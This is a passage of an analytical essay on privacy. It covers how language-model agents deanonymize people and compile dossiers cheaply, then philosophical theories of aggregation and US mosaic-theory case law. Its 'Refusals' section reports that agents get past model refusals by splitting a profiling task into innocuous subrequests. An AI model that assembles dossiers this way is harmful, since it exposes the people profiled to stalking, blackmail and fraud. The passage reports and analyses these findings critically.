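Lermen and colleagues also built a more controlled attack, which matches an account against a fixed list of candidates. It uses the same logic as the Netflix study but works on ordinary writing. A language model extracts details about the account's owner, a search narrows the list to the most similar candidates, and a model compares those candidates in detail. The attack reports a match only if confidence in it is high enough. At 90% precision, its recall was up to 68%, while the best method without a language model had a recall near zero.

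The "up to" figure is the top of a wide range. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1% for matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for the older method. For matching people across film discussion groups on Reddit, it was only 2.8%. Most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test came from the detailed comparison step, and recall was 4.4% without it. That step does the part of the job that used to require an investigator's patience and judgement.

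Precision also depends on how many of the writers are on the list, and most of these tests assumed that all of them were. Suppose the attack tries 1,000 writers with a recall of 68% and a precision of 90%. It names 680 people correctly and about 76 wrongly. If only 100 of the writers are on the list and the attack still makes about 76 wrong guesses, it names just 68 people correctly, and more than half of its answers are wrong. Each wrong answer names a real person, who is then in the position of the Cornell graduate whom strangers mistook for one of the accused. An attacker could require more confidence before naming anyone, but would then identify fewer people.

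The researchers think the language models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognize, and that their main advantage is that they cost less. This supports the threshold model. A careful human reader would also have identified Pruitt from her finishing time.

### Ten minutes and three dollars

Chen and colleagues (May 2026) report the lowest price for a whole profile. They say their agent can reconstruct one with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3. They tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all computer scientists.

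The three tiers of exposure introduced above can also be read as three levels of effort. Anyone with a search engine could find a fact stated outright in a source. Finding a fact that was only implied by one source took an attentive reader, and finding one that emerged only from several sources took an investigator. An agent searches, reads and compares sources in a single run, so finding facts in the third tier no longer requires an investigator.

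How well it does so depended on the language model inside the agent:

| | Facts found per person | Share correct | Minutes per person | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 | 3% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 | – |

Only the GPT-4o version was both more than 90% accurate and faster than ten minutes, but it refused almost a third of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer and was slightly more accurate, but it took twice as long as the headline figure.

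For each person, the agent using Gemini found about 89 correct facts and seven wrong ones, while the human experts found 15 facts, all correct, in slightly less time. A court would want the experts' results because they contain no errors, but a fraudster who needs a convincing opening for a phone call would want the agent's longer list, since he could try another fact if one turned out to be wrong.

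Computer scientists are easy targets because their papers, employers and professional pages are online and well organized. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, to test how much an agent could find in the worst case. A search on a retired bus driver could cost much more or find almost nothing. But the models were already old when the study appeared (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the figures probably understate what current models can do with the same 30 people.

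### Refusals

Paleka and colleagues asked their volunteers what an AI assistant should do when someone asks it to profile a person. According to 爱范儿, 42% said it should usually refuse and 14% said it should usually help. The other 44% took neither position, perhaps because they thought it depends on who is asking. A landlord, a journalist and a woman checking a first date might all make the same request. The volunteers had agreed to have an agent investigate them and had then read the result, so they knew more about the subject than most people, but they were not representative of the public.

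Chen and colleagues' results suggest that refusals were unreliable. Without the web access they needed to do the task, Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of requests and Qwen3 Coder refused 97%. Once they could search the web, neither refused any. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its "deep research" mode, which carries out a long search and writes a report, but refused 3% inside the researchers' own agent.

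A likely explanation is that the agent never gives the model the whole task. It prompts the model to write a few search queries, then to extract the relevant facts from a page, then to compare them with the facts already collected. Each request looks like ordinary office work, so none is obviously intrusive.

### The threshold at the new prices

The table applies the threshold model to these prices. It again uses the blackmailer for whom a useful secret is worth $2,000, and it counts only the cost of the search. The price of a dossier compiled by hand is the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours multiplied by the professionals' average rate of $72 an hour.

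| Search | Cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, 55% of questions | $284 | 1 in 7 |
| Agent, 55% of questions | $16 | 1 in 125 |
| Agent, 78% of questions | $70 | 1 in 29 |
| Full dossier by hand | $2,160 | Never worthwhile |
| Full dossier by agent | $100 | 1 in 20 |
| Chen and colleagues' profile | $3 | 1 in 667 |

The searches deliver different things, so only the first three rows can be compared with one another, and the two full dossiers with each other. For the full dossiers, the agent changes whether the blackmailer would order one at all. A dossier compiled by hand would cost more than the secret is worth, so he would not order one even about somebody he knew to have a secret. With an agent, he could order dossiers on 20 people, find a secret in only one, and not lose money.

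The volunteers' ratings give a rough idea of how often he would be right. If 27% of dossiers contain something seriously harmful, an investigator who picks people at random pays for about 3.7 dossiers to get one harmful one, which costs $370 with an agent and $8,000 by hand. With an agent, he would profit if a harmful dossier were worth more than $370 to him on average. This estimate of his prospects is generous, because a fact can be harmful without being profitable, and some of the harm that volunteers had in mind may have come from false statements. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of about 20 before each useful dossier cost him $8,000 again.

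It is harder to say how many people have crossed the threshold, because none of the three experiments measured how many were just below it. If the number of people worth investigating is inversely proportional to the cost of a search, making the search 18 times cheaper exposes 18 times as many people. If the number grows only with the square root of the cost reduction, it exposes about four times as many. An investigator who faces large legal risks may not investigate anyone new.

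For an organization that wants dossiers on everyone, the total cost matters more than the cost per person. Compiling dossiers by hand on all 100,000 residents of Pruitt's town would take three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 full-time investigators, and cost $216 million. At $100 each, an agent could produce them for $10 million. The organization would also avoid hiring 1,500 people, any of whom might object to the project or tell a newspaper about it.

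These prices are for information that someone has put online. None of the experiments tested whether an agent can get a clerk to open a filing cabinet or persuade a neighbour to talk, and the cost of doing so in person has not fallen by a factor of 18. Residents of a county that keeps its old arrest records only on paper still have much of the obscurity that the Supreme Court recognized in 1989, but they lose it when the county scans the files.

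## Can true, public facts add up to a wrong?

Joan Pruitt lost her practical obscurity when searching became cheap, but it does not follow that someone who compiles a dossier on her wrongs her. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. Each fact in the dossier is public.
2. Learning a public fact about someone wrongs nobody.
3. Combining facts that one is free to know wrongs nobody.
4. So the dossier wrongs nobody.

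Organizations rely on this argument in practice. In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. Anyone on Twitter could sign up. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if someone seemed to be in distress. It did not tell the people it scanned or ask for their consent. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) quotes the charity's explanation that all the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". So many people objected that Samaritans took the app down for good after nine days.

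The objectors may have been right, but their anger does not show which step of the argument fails. Philosophers and economists have defended the argument better than the charity did.

### The sceptic's best case

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, Posner (1978) treats privacy as the concealment of information and asks what people gain from it. He thinks they often gain by misleading others, as when a worker hides a serious illness from his employer or a man hides his sterility from his fiancée. Posner argues that people "sell" themselves much as shops sell goods, and that nobody thinks a shop should be free to hide defects. Those who deal with such people therefore have a legitimate interest in finding out the truth. He even defends gossip columns, because readers learn from other people's lives what to copy and what to avoid.

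He would still restrict eavesdropping, because people who feared it would speak more guardedly and communication would suffer. But reading race results and property records is not eavesdropping.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, mainly over one's property and one's person. On her view, someone who secretly looks at a picture in your safe violates your right over the picture, and adding that he violated your privacy explains nothing more. An act that violates none of these other rights doesn't violate the right to privacy either. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* quotes her example of acquaintances who swap very personal gossip that they all obtained properly. She concludes that they violate no right.

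This argument favors someone compiling a dossier. Pruitt doesn't own the race results, the newsletter or the county's records, and nobody has touched her. Brookings' *Databuse* adds that people often give up such data in exchange for some benefit, knowing that others will mine it.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* proposes an Inference Principle that supports the third step. Under this principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The principle is appealing because inference is often involuntary. Someone who knows two facts that plainly imply a third cannot obey a duty not to notice it.

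Posner's argument covers less than the sceptic needs, though. Pruitt isn't misleading anybody about her Tuesdays. Posner says that people conceal a high income partly to avoid thieves and kidnappers, and a woman who doesn't want strangers to know when she is alone has the same kind of reason. He also thinks magazines should be free to sell their subscriber lists without asking, because a list reveals only trivial things that nobody can use to do subscribers substantial harm. But a list that is trivial on its own may no longer be trivial once someone combines it with another.

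Posner's objection to eavesdropping also begins to apply to dossiers once they are cheap. He found it hard to imagine people taking effective measures against casual prying, which was reasonable in 1978, when prying took an afternoon. If any stranger can order a profile for a few dollars, a runner may stop writing about her route, and a school may stop thanking volunteers by name. Posner wanted to protect private conversation because he wanted to prevent this kind of loss.

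Under Thomson's method, a dossier can be wrong even if privacy reduces to other rights, because it may violate one of those. If people's rights over their person include a right not to be exposed to serious danger without good reason, then someone who gives a stalker Pruitt's timetable may violate it. A similar suggestion from Pomona College is that gossip might violate a right not to be caused distress.

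### Privacy in public

The claim that learning a public fact wrongs nobody once seemed too obvious to need defending. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum calls what this claim leaves out "the problem of privacy in public". She argues that theories of privacy had concentrated on intimate information and on intrusion by governments. She attributes this partly to the terms theorists used. They divided life into a private realm and a public one, which seemed to imply that privacy had no place in the public realm.

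Her main example is a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It was to contain information about some 120 million people in the United States, including their addresses, ages, marital status, household incomes and likely purchases. Some of the information was inferred. After an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, the companies cancelled the product but insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum observes that later data gathering went far beyond the cancelled disc. The protesters had won without establishing a principle, so their victory did little to help people fighting later cases.

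Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers such a principle. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. Each setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has norms about who may pass what to whom. A description of a flow needs five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes, for example in confidence, for payment or because the law requires it.

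Pruitt's dossier and its four sources look like this:

| | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race result | Race organizers | Runners and spectators | Pruitt as a competitor | Name, town, time | Open, so that anyone can check the placings |
| Newsletter | School | Families | Her husband as a helper | Rehearsal times, thanks | Shared to inform and to thank |
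| Property record | County | Anyone | Pruitt as an owner | Name, address | Public by law, so that people can check who owns what |
| Forum post | Runner under a pseudonym | Other runners | The same runner | Habits, feelings | Shared on the footing that readers don't know who she is |
| Dossier | AI agent | Whoever ordered it | Pruitt as a target | Where she is alone, and when | Supplied on request, without her knowledge |

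The dossier differs from each of its sources, most clearly in the type of information. Nobody in the first four rows disclosed where Pruitt is alone on Tuesdays.

The incoming flows look much more innocent. The county gives its records to anyone who asks, for any purpose, so an agent that downloads one breaks no norm. Roughly the same is true of the race result and the newsletter. Someone who checked the agent's sources one at a time might object only to the attempt to unmask the forum account. They would have to examine what the agent produces from those sources to catch the rest of the problem.

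Contextual integrity therefore only partly undermines the sceptic's second step. It shows that "public" describes who can access a fact and leaves open what they may do with it, but it doesn't show that a stranger who reads a school newsletter wrongs anyone.

Rumbold and Wilson have better counterexamples. In one, an email full of salacious details arrives at the wrong address. They think the recipient clearly should not read it, let alone pass it on. In another, your neighbours have a loud and very personal argument without realizing that anyone can hear. You can't help hearing that they are arguing, but Rumbold and Wilson think you owe it to your neighbours not to follow the details. Thomson considered a similar case and disagreed. She wrote that stopping in the street to listen to a quarrelling couple is "at worst bad, Not Nice, not done by the best people", but that it violates no right.

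American courts have had similar disputes. Most people would probably agree with Rumbold and Wilson about the email, so the second step is false as a general rule. But it seems true of most facts in Pruitt's dossier, considered individually.

Nissenbaum's theory also works less well when the recipient belongs to no setting. If an employer orders the dossier, the norms of hiring apply, and they allow checks on an applicant's qualifications more readily than a search for her running routes. No such norms cover a stranger with no connection to Pruitt, so the only norms left to apply are those of the settings where the facts first appeared.

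### What happens when norms change

Technology changes what people regard as normal. Suppose that in five years everyone looks up everyone they meet. Pruitt's dossier would then be acceptable under contextual integrity if we took the norms from current practice. Using older norms would avoid that result, but it would also rule out every new practice, including the ones people come to like, such as caller ID.

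*Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes how people get used to losing a little privacy at a time to doorbell cameras, smart glasses and watches. Because the law uses social norms to decide what counts as a violation, it ignores each small loss and so helps make surveillance normal. As with the facts in a dossier, no single loss seems worth objecting to.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established norms, but lets a new practice override them if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better. Caller display passes this test easily, since it helps households decide whether to pick up the phone. Unmasking people on a running forum would fail even if everybody did it, because the forum exists so that runners can talk freely, and they will talk less freely if strangers can find out who they are.

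So under the theory, a practice isn't necessarily acceptable just because it has spread, but the judgment now depends mostly on the purposes, and people disagree about them. A property register might exist to settle who owns a piece of land, or to let citizens see who owns their town. A landlord and a tenants' union could both follow Nissenbaum's method and reach opposite conclusions about a tool that compiles everything a person owns.

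Norms also differ between groups. Rumbold and Wilson imagine a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman in her garden with her hair down. Sharing it in her own community could be a serious violation, while people in an English village might see nothing private in it. They conclude that a society's most common norms cannot settle what a person may reasonably expect, and that we should allow for the chance that she belongs to a minority. Researchers who test whether AI systems follow contextual norms must also choose whose norms to use. A system that applied the majority's norms to everyone would do the most damage to people with unusual reasons for privacy.

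### Combining and inferring

Permissible acts can add up to an impermissible one, which is a problem for the sceptic's third step, that combining permitted facts wrongs nobody. A man may drive down any street in town, for example, but he may not follow the same woman down every street she takes.

Solove writes that with aggregation, "The whole becomes greater than the parts" (quoted in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*). He distinguishes aggregation from identification, which connects data to an actual person, and from secondary use, which puts data to a purpose unrelated to the one for which the person supplied it. A company that stored ten years of posts by a pseudonymous runner without knowing who she is would be doing a great deal of aggregation and very little identification. Pruitt's dossier involves all three, so a defence of combining facts would justify only part of it.

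Like Thomson, Solove denies that everything called privacy has one thing in common. He borrows the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that games resemble each other in overlapping ways although no feature belongs to all of them. Thomson concludes that privacy explains nothing by itself, while Solove concludes that lawmakers should look at particular problems, such as aggregation. Solove's approach answers the objection that aggregation doesn't fit a definition of privacy, but it doesn't provide a test for when aggregation wrongs someone.

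Thomson argued that people can give up their right over a picture by accident, for instance by leaving it where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it. By the same logic, someone who publishes a fact also gives up their right over whatever others can infer from it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car still owns it, even though she was careless.

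Their main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online under her own name to encourage others to donate theirs for research. She doesn't realize that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder, which she has kept secret. A researcher called Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her illness, so in their view Brian violates her right to privacy.

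This seems right about Brian, but the principle threatens to condemn far too much. Everyone infers things all the time, from a colleague's new clothes or a sister's mood at dinner. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he set out to deduce her illness from her anecdotes, Rumbold and Wilson accept that he would infringe her right merely by trying. They then limit the damage:

- Nobody has a duty to avoid an inference that they can't help making. If a friend claims to have trained all summer as a chef, one taste of his coq au vin may be enough to refute him.
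- The right covers facts about what people have done and what has happened to them, and leaves others free to judge their character.
- Other considerations can outweigh the right, so an infringement may be justified.
- The duty applies only to information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private.

The exception for inferences that people can't help making removes much of the appeal of the Inference Principle. When an agent runs dozens of searches, compares the results and follows up the gaps, its inferences are unlike those of someone tasting a stew, because its user chose to start the inquiry.

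The theory fits Pruitt's case with some gaps. She published only the forum posts, and certainly did not mean them to reveal where a named woman would be alone. A stranger has every reason to think she would object. But Rumbold and Wilson's categories cover inferences from information that was once private, not from records that have always been public, such as a property register. Their test also works best when someone knows what he will find. A person who orders a full dossier doesn't know whether it will contain an affair or a list of hobbies. He might still have a duty to hesitate, given that 27% of the volunteers who read their own dossiers thought the contents could do serious harm.

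The philosopher Lauritz Aastrup Munch goes further, arguing that inferring a secret can be morally equivalent to taking it. Suppose one person uses an X-ray device to look into your safe, and another predicts its contents just as reliably from data about you. Munch argues that there need not be a morally relevant difference between the two. Thomson could answer that you own the safe but not the data. But that distinction is little comfort if you care more about the secret than about the safe.

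Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a legal "right to reasonable inferences" to address this concern. It would apply to inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, and to ones that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Whoever controls the data would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose of the processing, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person concerned could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

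An accurate inference can fail this test. If an employer could reliably predict from shopping records which applicants were pregnant, its method would pass on reliability but fail on acceptability and relevance. The proposal therefore rules out some true inferences that a rule about accuracy would allow. It helps less when an inference is true, relevant and drawn from acceptable data, because such an inference is reasonable by its standards even if the person hates it. It also depends on having an organization that can be made to explain itself, so it would do little about a man trying to find out on his own where Pruitt runs.

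### Four ways to learn about Tuesdays

Philosophers disagree about what losing privacy consists of. Some hold that people have privacy as long as they control information about themselves (the control account), while others hold that people have it as long as others don't actually get that information (the access account). According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, perhaps most of those who think the right to privacy is more than a cluster of other rights see it as a right of control.

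Four imaginary cases separate the two accounts. In each, the fact in question is that Pruitt runs alone by the reservoir on Tuesdays:

- **The attentive neighbour.** A man across the road has seen her set off every Tuesday for years.
- **The hired detective.** A stranger pays a detective to watch her from public paths for a month and report what he sees.
- **The lucky guess.** A man who knows nothing about her habits guesses the place and the time, and happens to be right.
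- **The unread dossier.** An AI agent compiles everything and saves it on a server, but no human ever opens the file.

| | Control account | Access account |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Little lost, since she knows he can see her and could take another route | Lost, since he knows when she is out alone |
| Detective | Lost, since she cannot respond to a watcher she doesn't know about | Lost, but no more than to the neighbour |
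| Guess | Nothing lost, since no information about her reached him | Lost only if a lucky true belief counts as access |
| Unread dossier | Lost, since somebody else decides who may open it | Nothing lost yet |

The neighbour and the detective end up knowing the same thing, yet most people would mind the detective much more. The control account explains this better. Someone can also know a great deal about people and still respect their privacy. Rumbold and Wilson quote the writer Jane Jacobs on Joe Cornacchia, who ran a delicatessen in her street and kept keys for a dozen or so local people. He could see whom they let into their homes, and considered it none of his business.

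In a real case like the detective's, General Motors had the consumer advocate Ralph Nader followed and his acquaintances questioned to try to discredit him. Posner reports that the court upheld the company's right to do both. An AI agent can be used for the detective's purpose at a cost closer to the neighbour's, so it would be a mistake to defend it by pointing out that neighbours have always noticed things.

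The lucky guess shows that access comes in degrees. A stranger who knows only that Pruitt ran the race can do little more than guess who she is. A second stranger, who also knows about the orchestra and the reservoir, arguably knows who she is, but there is no obvious point between the two at which a guess becomes access. Where that point lies matters less on the control account, because we can ask where the second stranger got the information and whether Pruitt had any say in it.

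The unread dossier is harder for the access account to explain. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch starts from the view that you lose privacy when somebody learns something about you. If an intelligence agency stores your phone records and nobody looks at them, nobody has learned anything, but many people still feel that the agency has wronged them. Munch therefore separates privacy from the right to privacy, so that an agency can violate the right without reducing anyone's privacy. He bases the right on protection from inquiry.

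*Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects this account and argues that the puzzle has a simple solution that also applies outside privacy. In a property example from Rumbold and Wilson, a neighbour who has a key so that he can water the flowers uses it to swim in the pool. He violates the owner's rights even if he leaves everything as he found it. It should be no surprise that someone can violate rights in the same way with phone records.

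Unlike the neighbour or the detective, an AI agent can compile and act on a dossier without any human learning what is in it. Suppose an insurer's agent compiles one on Pruitt, raises her premium because she runs alone in the dark, and deletes the file. If only a human mind can have access, the access account implies that she has lost no privacy, even though she is paying more because of what was in the dossier. Defenders of that account would have to count the agent as someone who can know things, or say that the wrong lies entirely in how the information was used.

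### Wronging and harming

The neighbour in the pool wrongs the owner without harming her. The reverse can happen too. If the man who made the lucky guess goes to the reservoir and attacks Pruitt, he harms her, but his guess didn't wrong her. The four conditions for an aggregation harm require only that combining facts left someone worse off or made that possible, so a case can meet them even if the sceptic is right that the compiler wronged nobody.

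Harm can also come before anyone discloses anything. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued this in 1995 about proposed systems that would record where cars went. Anyone can see a car on a public road, so each trip is public. But whoever held all the records could see a driver's life as if from a single hidden point. Reiman compared this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. Reiman thought people who know they are visible in this way start to see themselves through the observer's eyes and act more conventionally, whether or not anyone is watching.

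Pruitt could suffer this harm even if nobody compiled a dossier on her. She might read about what agents can do, delete her forum account and start running on a treadmill. She would then lose the best hour of her week, and she could accuse nobody, since no one has looked her up. The developers who made such searches easy contributed to her loss, but so did the journalist who told her about them. A rule against compiling certain dossiers would help her only if she trusted others to obey it.

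Using a dossier may be a separate wrong from compiling it, as when a company uses true facts to manipulate the person it describes. But few people would accept that only the use can be wrong if the file were about them. That compromise with the sceptic would cover the insurer and the attacker, but it would leave Pruitt with no complaint against a stranger who spent every evening updating a file on her, as long as he never used it.

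### Reporters and searchers

Any argument against the sceptic must allow for people who combine public facts for good reasons. A reporter might compare a minister's declared income with property registers and photographs of his holidays, and show that he could not have paid for them honestly. The minister did not intend to reveal this and would have wanted to keep it private, so on Rumbold and Wilson's account the reporter infringes his right. The infringement is justified if the public's interest in knowing about corruption outweighs that right. Nissenbaum's approach can also permit the reporting, but without finding any infringement, because citizens may scrutinize how their ministers get rich. Posner's argument about unmasking also fits the minister much better than it fits Pruitt, since the minister presents himself as honest to keep his job.

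None of these arguments justifies everything the reporter might find. The same photographs could reveal that the minister's daughter has an eating disorder, which has nothing to do with his income. Rumbold and Wilson similarly argue that catching a murderer can justify a detective in learning some details of a suspect's life and sharing them with some colleagues, but not in learning everything or telling everyone.

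They also distinguish between tools that look alike. They think it may be acceptable to analyse tweets for signs of seasonal flu, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their coughs don't seem to mind others knowing. They object to Samaritans Radar because most people treat suicidal thoughts as private. Radar could have saved lives, and that might have outweighed the intrusion if only people who would help had received its alerts. But the alerts went to any follower who signed up, who could be a friend or the person responsible for the distress.

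Searches for missing people raise the same difficulty. A family looking for a teenager could reasonably ask an agent to combine her last posts, a friend's photographs and a bus timetable, and hardly anyone would say that they wronged her. A violent man could make the same request about the wife who left him, claiming that she is missing. The facts and the method would be identical, and the agent might be unable to tell the two requests apart. But the result can go first to someone other than the person who asked, who can speak to the missing person, tell the family that she is alive, and let her decide whether they also get her address.

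## Mosaic reasoning in American courts

The mosaic theory holds that a set of items can deserve protection even if no single item does. American courts first accepted it when the government used it to keep its own secrets. They began to take it seriously for people under government surveillance only decades later.

### Secrets made of harmless pieces

In the 1970s, opponents of the Vietnam War sued American intelligence officials for intercepting their messages. The government refused to say whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted any particular person's communications. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal. It compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces, and reasoned that foreign agencies could use even a yes or no to work out whom the NSA was watching.

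The Supreme Court took a similar view in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had carried out research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA program on controlling human behavior. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold their universities' names, because an observer might infer from a university which of its scientists had taken part.

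The inference in *Sims* is sound, and it works the same way as finding a student from her campus and a list of conference papers. Agencies relied on the mosaic theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but objects that agencies apply it in ways that nobody can prove wrong.

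Suppose a journalist asks for the catering bills of a military base. An official replies that an enemy who already knew certain other facts could use the bills to work out how many soldiers are there. To refute this, the journalist would have to know what those other facts are and who has them, and the official doesn't have to tell her. The official could say the same about the base's laundry bills, or almost any other document. Nobody can prove that a fact is harmless regardless of what else its reader knows, so an agency that only has to raise the possibility of harm will always win. Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely. A judge could, for example, make the agency explain in private which other facts it has in mind and what an enemy would infer from them.

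Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but people usually offer it as an argument for doing something. The government has been less willing to accept the argument when citizens make it. When a man objected in 2011 that police had tracked his car for four weeks, government lawyers replied that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. In 2026 they told the Supreme Court that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit.

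These positions can coexist as law, because a released document reaches every enemy at once, whereas the police are a single reader with a duty to investigate crime. But they are hard to reconcile as claims about information. In the secrecy cases, one small fact is dangerous because the reader may hold the others, and that reasoning also applies to police officers, who hold many other facts.

### One step at a time

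The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It restrains only the government, so it would not help Joan Pruitt against a stalker. If something the police do counts as a search, they generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If it doesn't count, the amendment lets officers do it to anybody without a reason. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents recorded a man's calls from a phone booth, a search has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

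Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. If an officer sees an expensive stereo in a flat, moves it to expose the serial number and writes the number down, a court asks whether each act was a search. Moving the stereo was a search. If no step is a search, the investigation as a whole isn't one either, however much the police learn from it. This is the legal form of the third step in the sceptic's argument, that combining permitted acts yields a permitted result.

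In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because a driver on public roads shows anyone who looks where he is going. The defendant warned that this rule would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, different principles might apply.

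### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

They arguably arrived with GPS. Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, and investigators suspected him of running a large cocaine business. They attached a GPS device to the Jeep he drove and recorded its movements for 28 days. The device reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving, and the record filled more than 2,000 pages. The police had a warrant, but they installed the device a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply, so it mattered whether they had needed one.

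In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the appeals court in Washington held that police had conducted a search by tracking Jones's car for a month. Judge Douglas Ginsburg accepted that strangers could see each of Jones's trips. But the chance that any stranger would see all of them over a month was "essentially nil", so Jones had not exposed the full set to the public. The trips also revealed more together than they did separately. One visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. Ginsburg cited the Supreme Court's ruling on rap sheets as precedent. Kerr named this reasoning the "mosaic theory" in a blog post on the day the decision appeared.

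The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the fact that the police had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices went further in separate opinions. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought that people expect the police not to catalogue every movement of a car for weeks, at least when investigating ordinary crimes. He thought four weeks of tracking was surely a search but did not say when it became one. Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits more or less at will.

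These opinions contain three different tests. Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have observed, Alito asked what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor asked what the government becomes able to find out. The judges didn't have to choose among these tests because all three would have protected Jones.

### Records that somebody else holds

The police can often learn where someone has been without following them, because a company already has a record of it. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that customers who reveal information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on.

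The doctrine makes it easy to compile a dossier, because if each record a company holds is unprotected, an investigator who judges each step separately can collect all of them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining as little as seven days of a person's phone location records is a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the cell towers to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. One company supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day. The Court stressed that police could use such records to reconstruct anyone's past movements cheaply, even if they had not suspected that person at the time. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far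 more than cheques or dialled numbers, and because people do not really share them. A phone creates the records simply by working, and modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

*Carpenter* did not decide whether fewer than seven days would also be a search.

Three years later, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, applied the same reasoning to an aerial camera programme. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed most of the city during the day. Each person appeared as a dot, and analysts could follow dots to and from the scene of a crime. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a divided court held that using the images was a search. Police could identify a person by following their dot for long enough to learn where they lived and what they usually did, and by comparing its path with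 other records.

Everyone in the photographs was outdoors, where others could see them, and no phone company was involved. The ruling therefore relies on accumulation even more than *Carpenter* does.

### How much is too much?

Kerr argued in 2012 that courts should reject the mosaic theory. He thought the worry behind it was legitimate, because new technology can give the police powers that the old rules never anticipated. His objection was that judges could not apply it consistently, and he supported this with a series of puzzles:

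- A GPS device switches on for one hour a day over 28 days. Is that 28 days of tracking, or 28 hours?
- Police track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for three more days some years later. If the limit is seven days, have they passed it?
- They follow him by GPS for six days, by phone records for three and in person for one. Do they add these together?
- State officers track him for five days and federal officers for another five. Does it matter whether they knew about each other?
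- A private company gathers the data and the police only analyse it. Who, if anyone, has conducted a search?

A warrant raises further difficulties, because it must describe the place officers will search, and a mosaic covers wherever the suspect goes. Kerr expected the technology to be obsolete by the time courts had answered such questions. He preferred that courts always treat certain steps as searches, as *Katz* did with recording calls.

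Kerr has since added a deeper objection in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026): "The invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know." Pruitt's link to the orchestra, for example, mattered far more to a stranger who already knew about the race and the reservoir. A seven-day limit counts every day equally, although one day's movements could reveal more, such as an affair, than a month of commuting.

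Priscilla Smith, one of his critics, argues in *Much Ado about Mosaics* (2013) that the debate over mosaics misses what troubled the justices, which was the sudden loss of "a privacy once taken for granted because it was expensive to invade". She can quote Alito, who wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". She thinks that combining facts does not necessarily invade anyone's privacy, and that discovering a single visit can. She would restrict surveillance by machines that run without human control, because they are easy to overuse, and would also ask whether the surveillance discourages people from exercising their rights.

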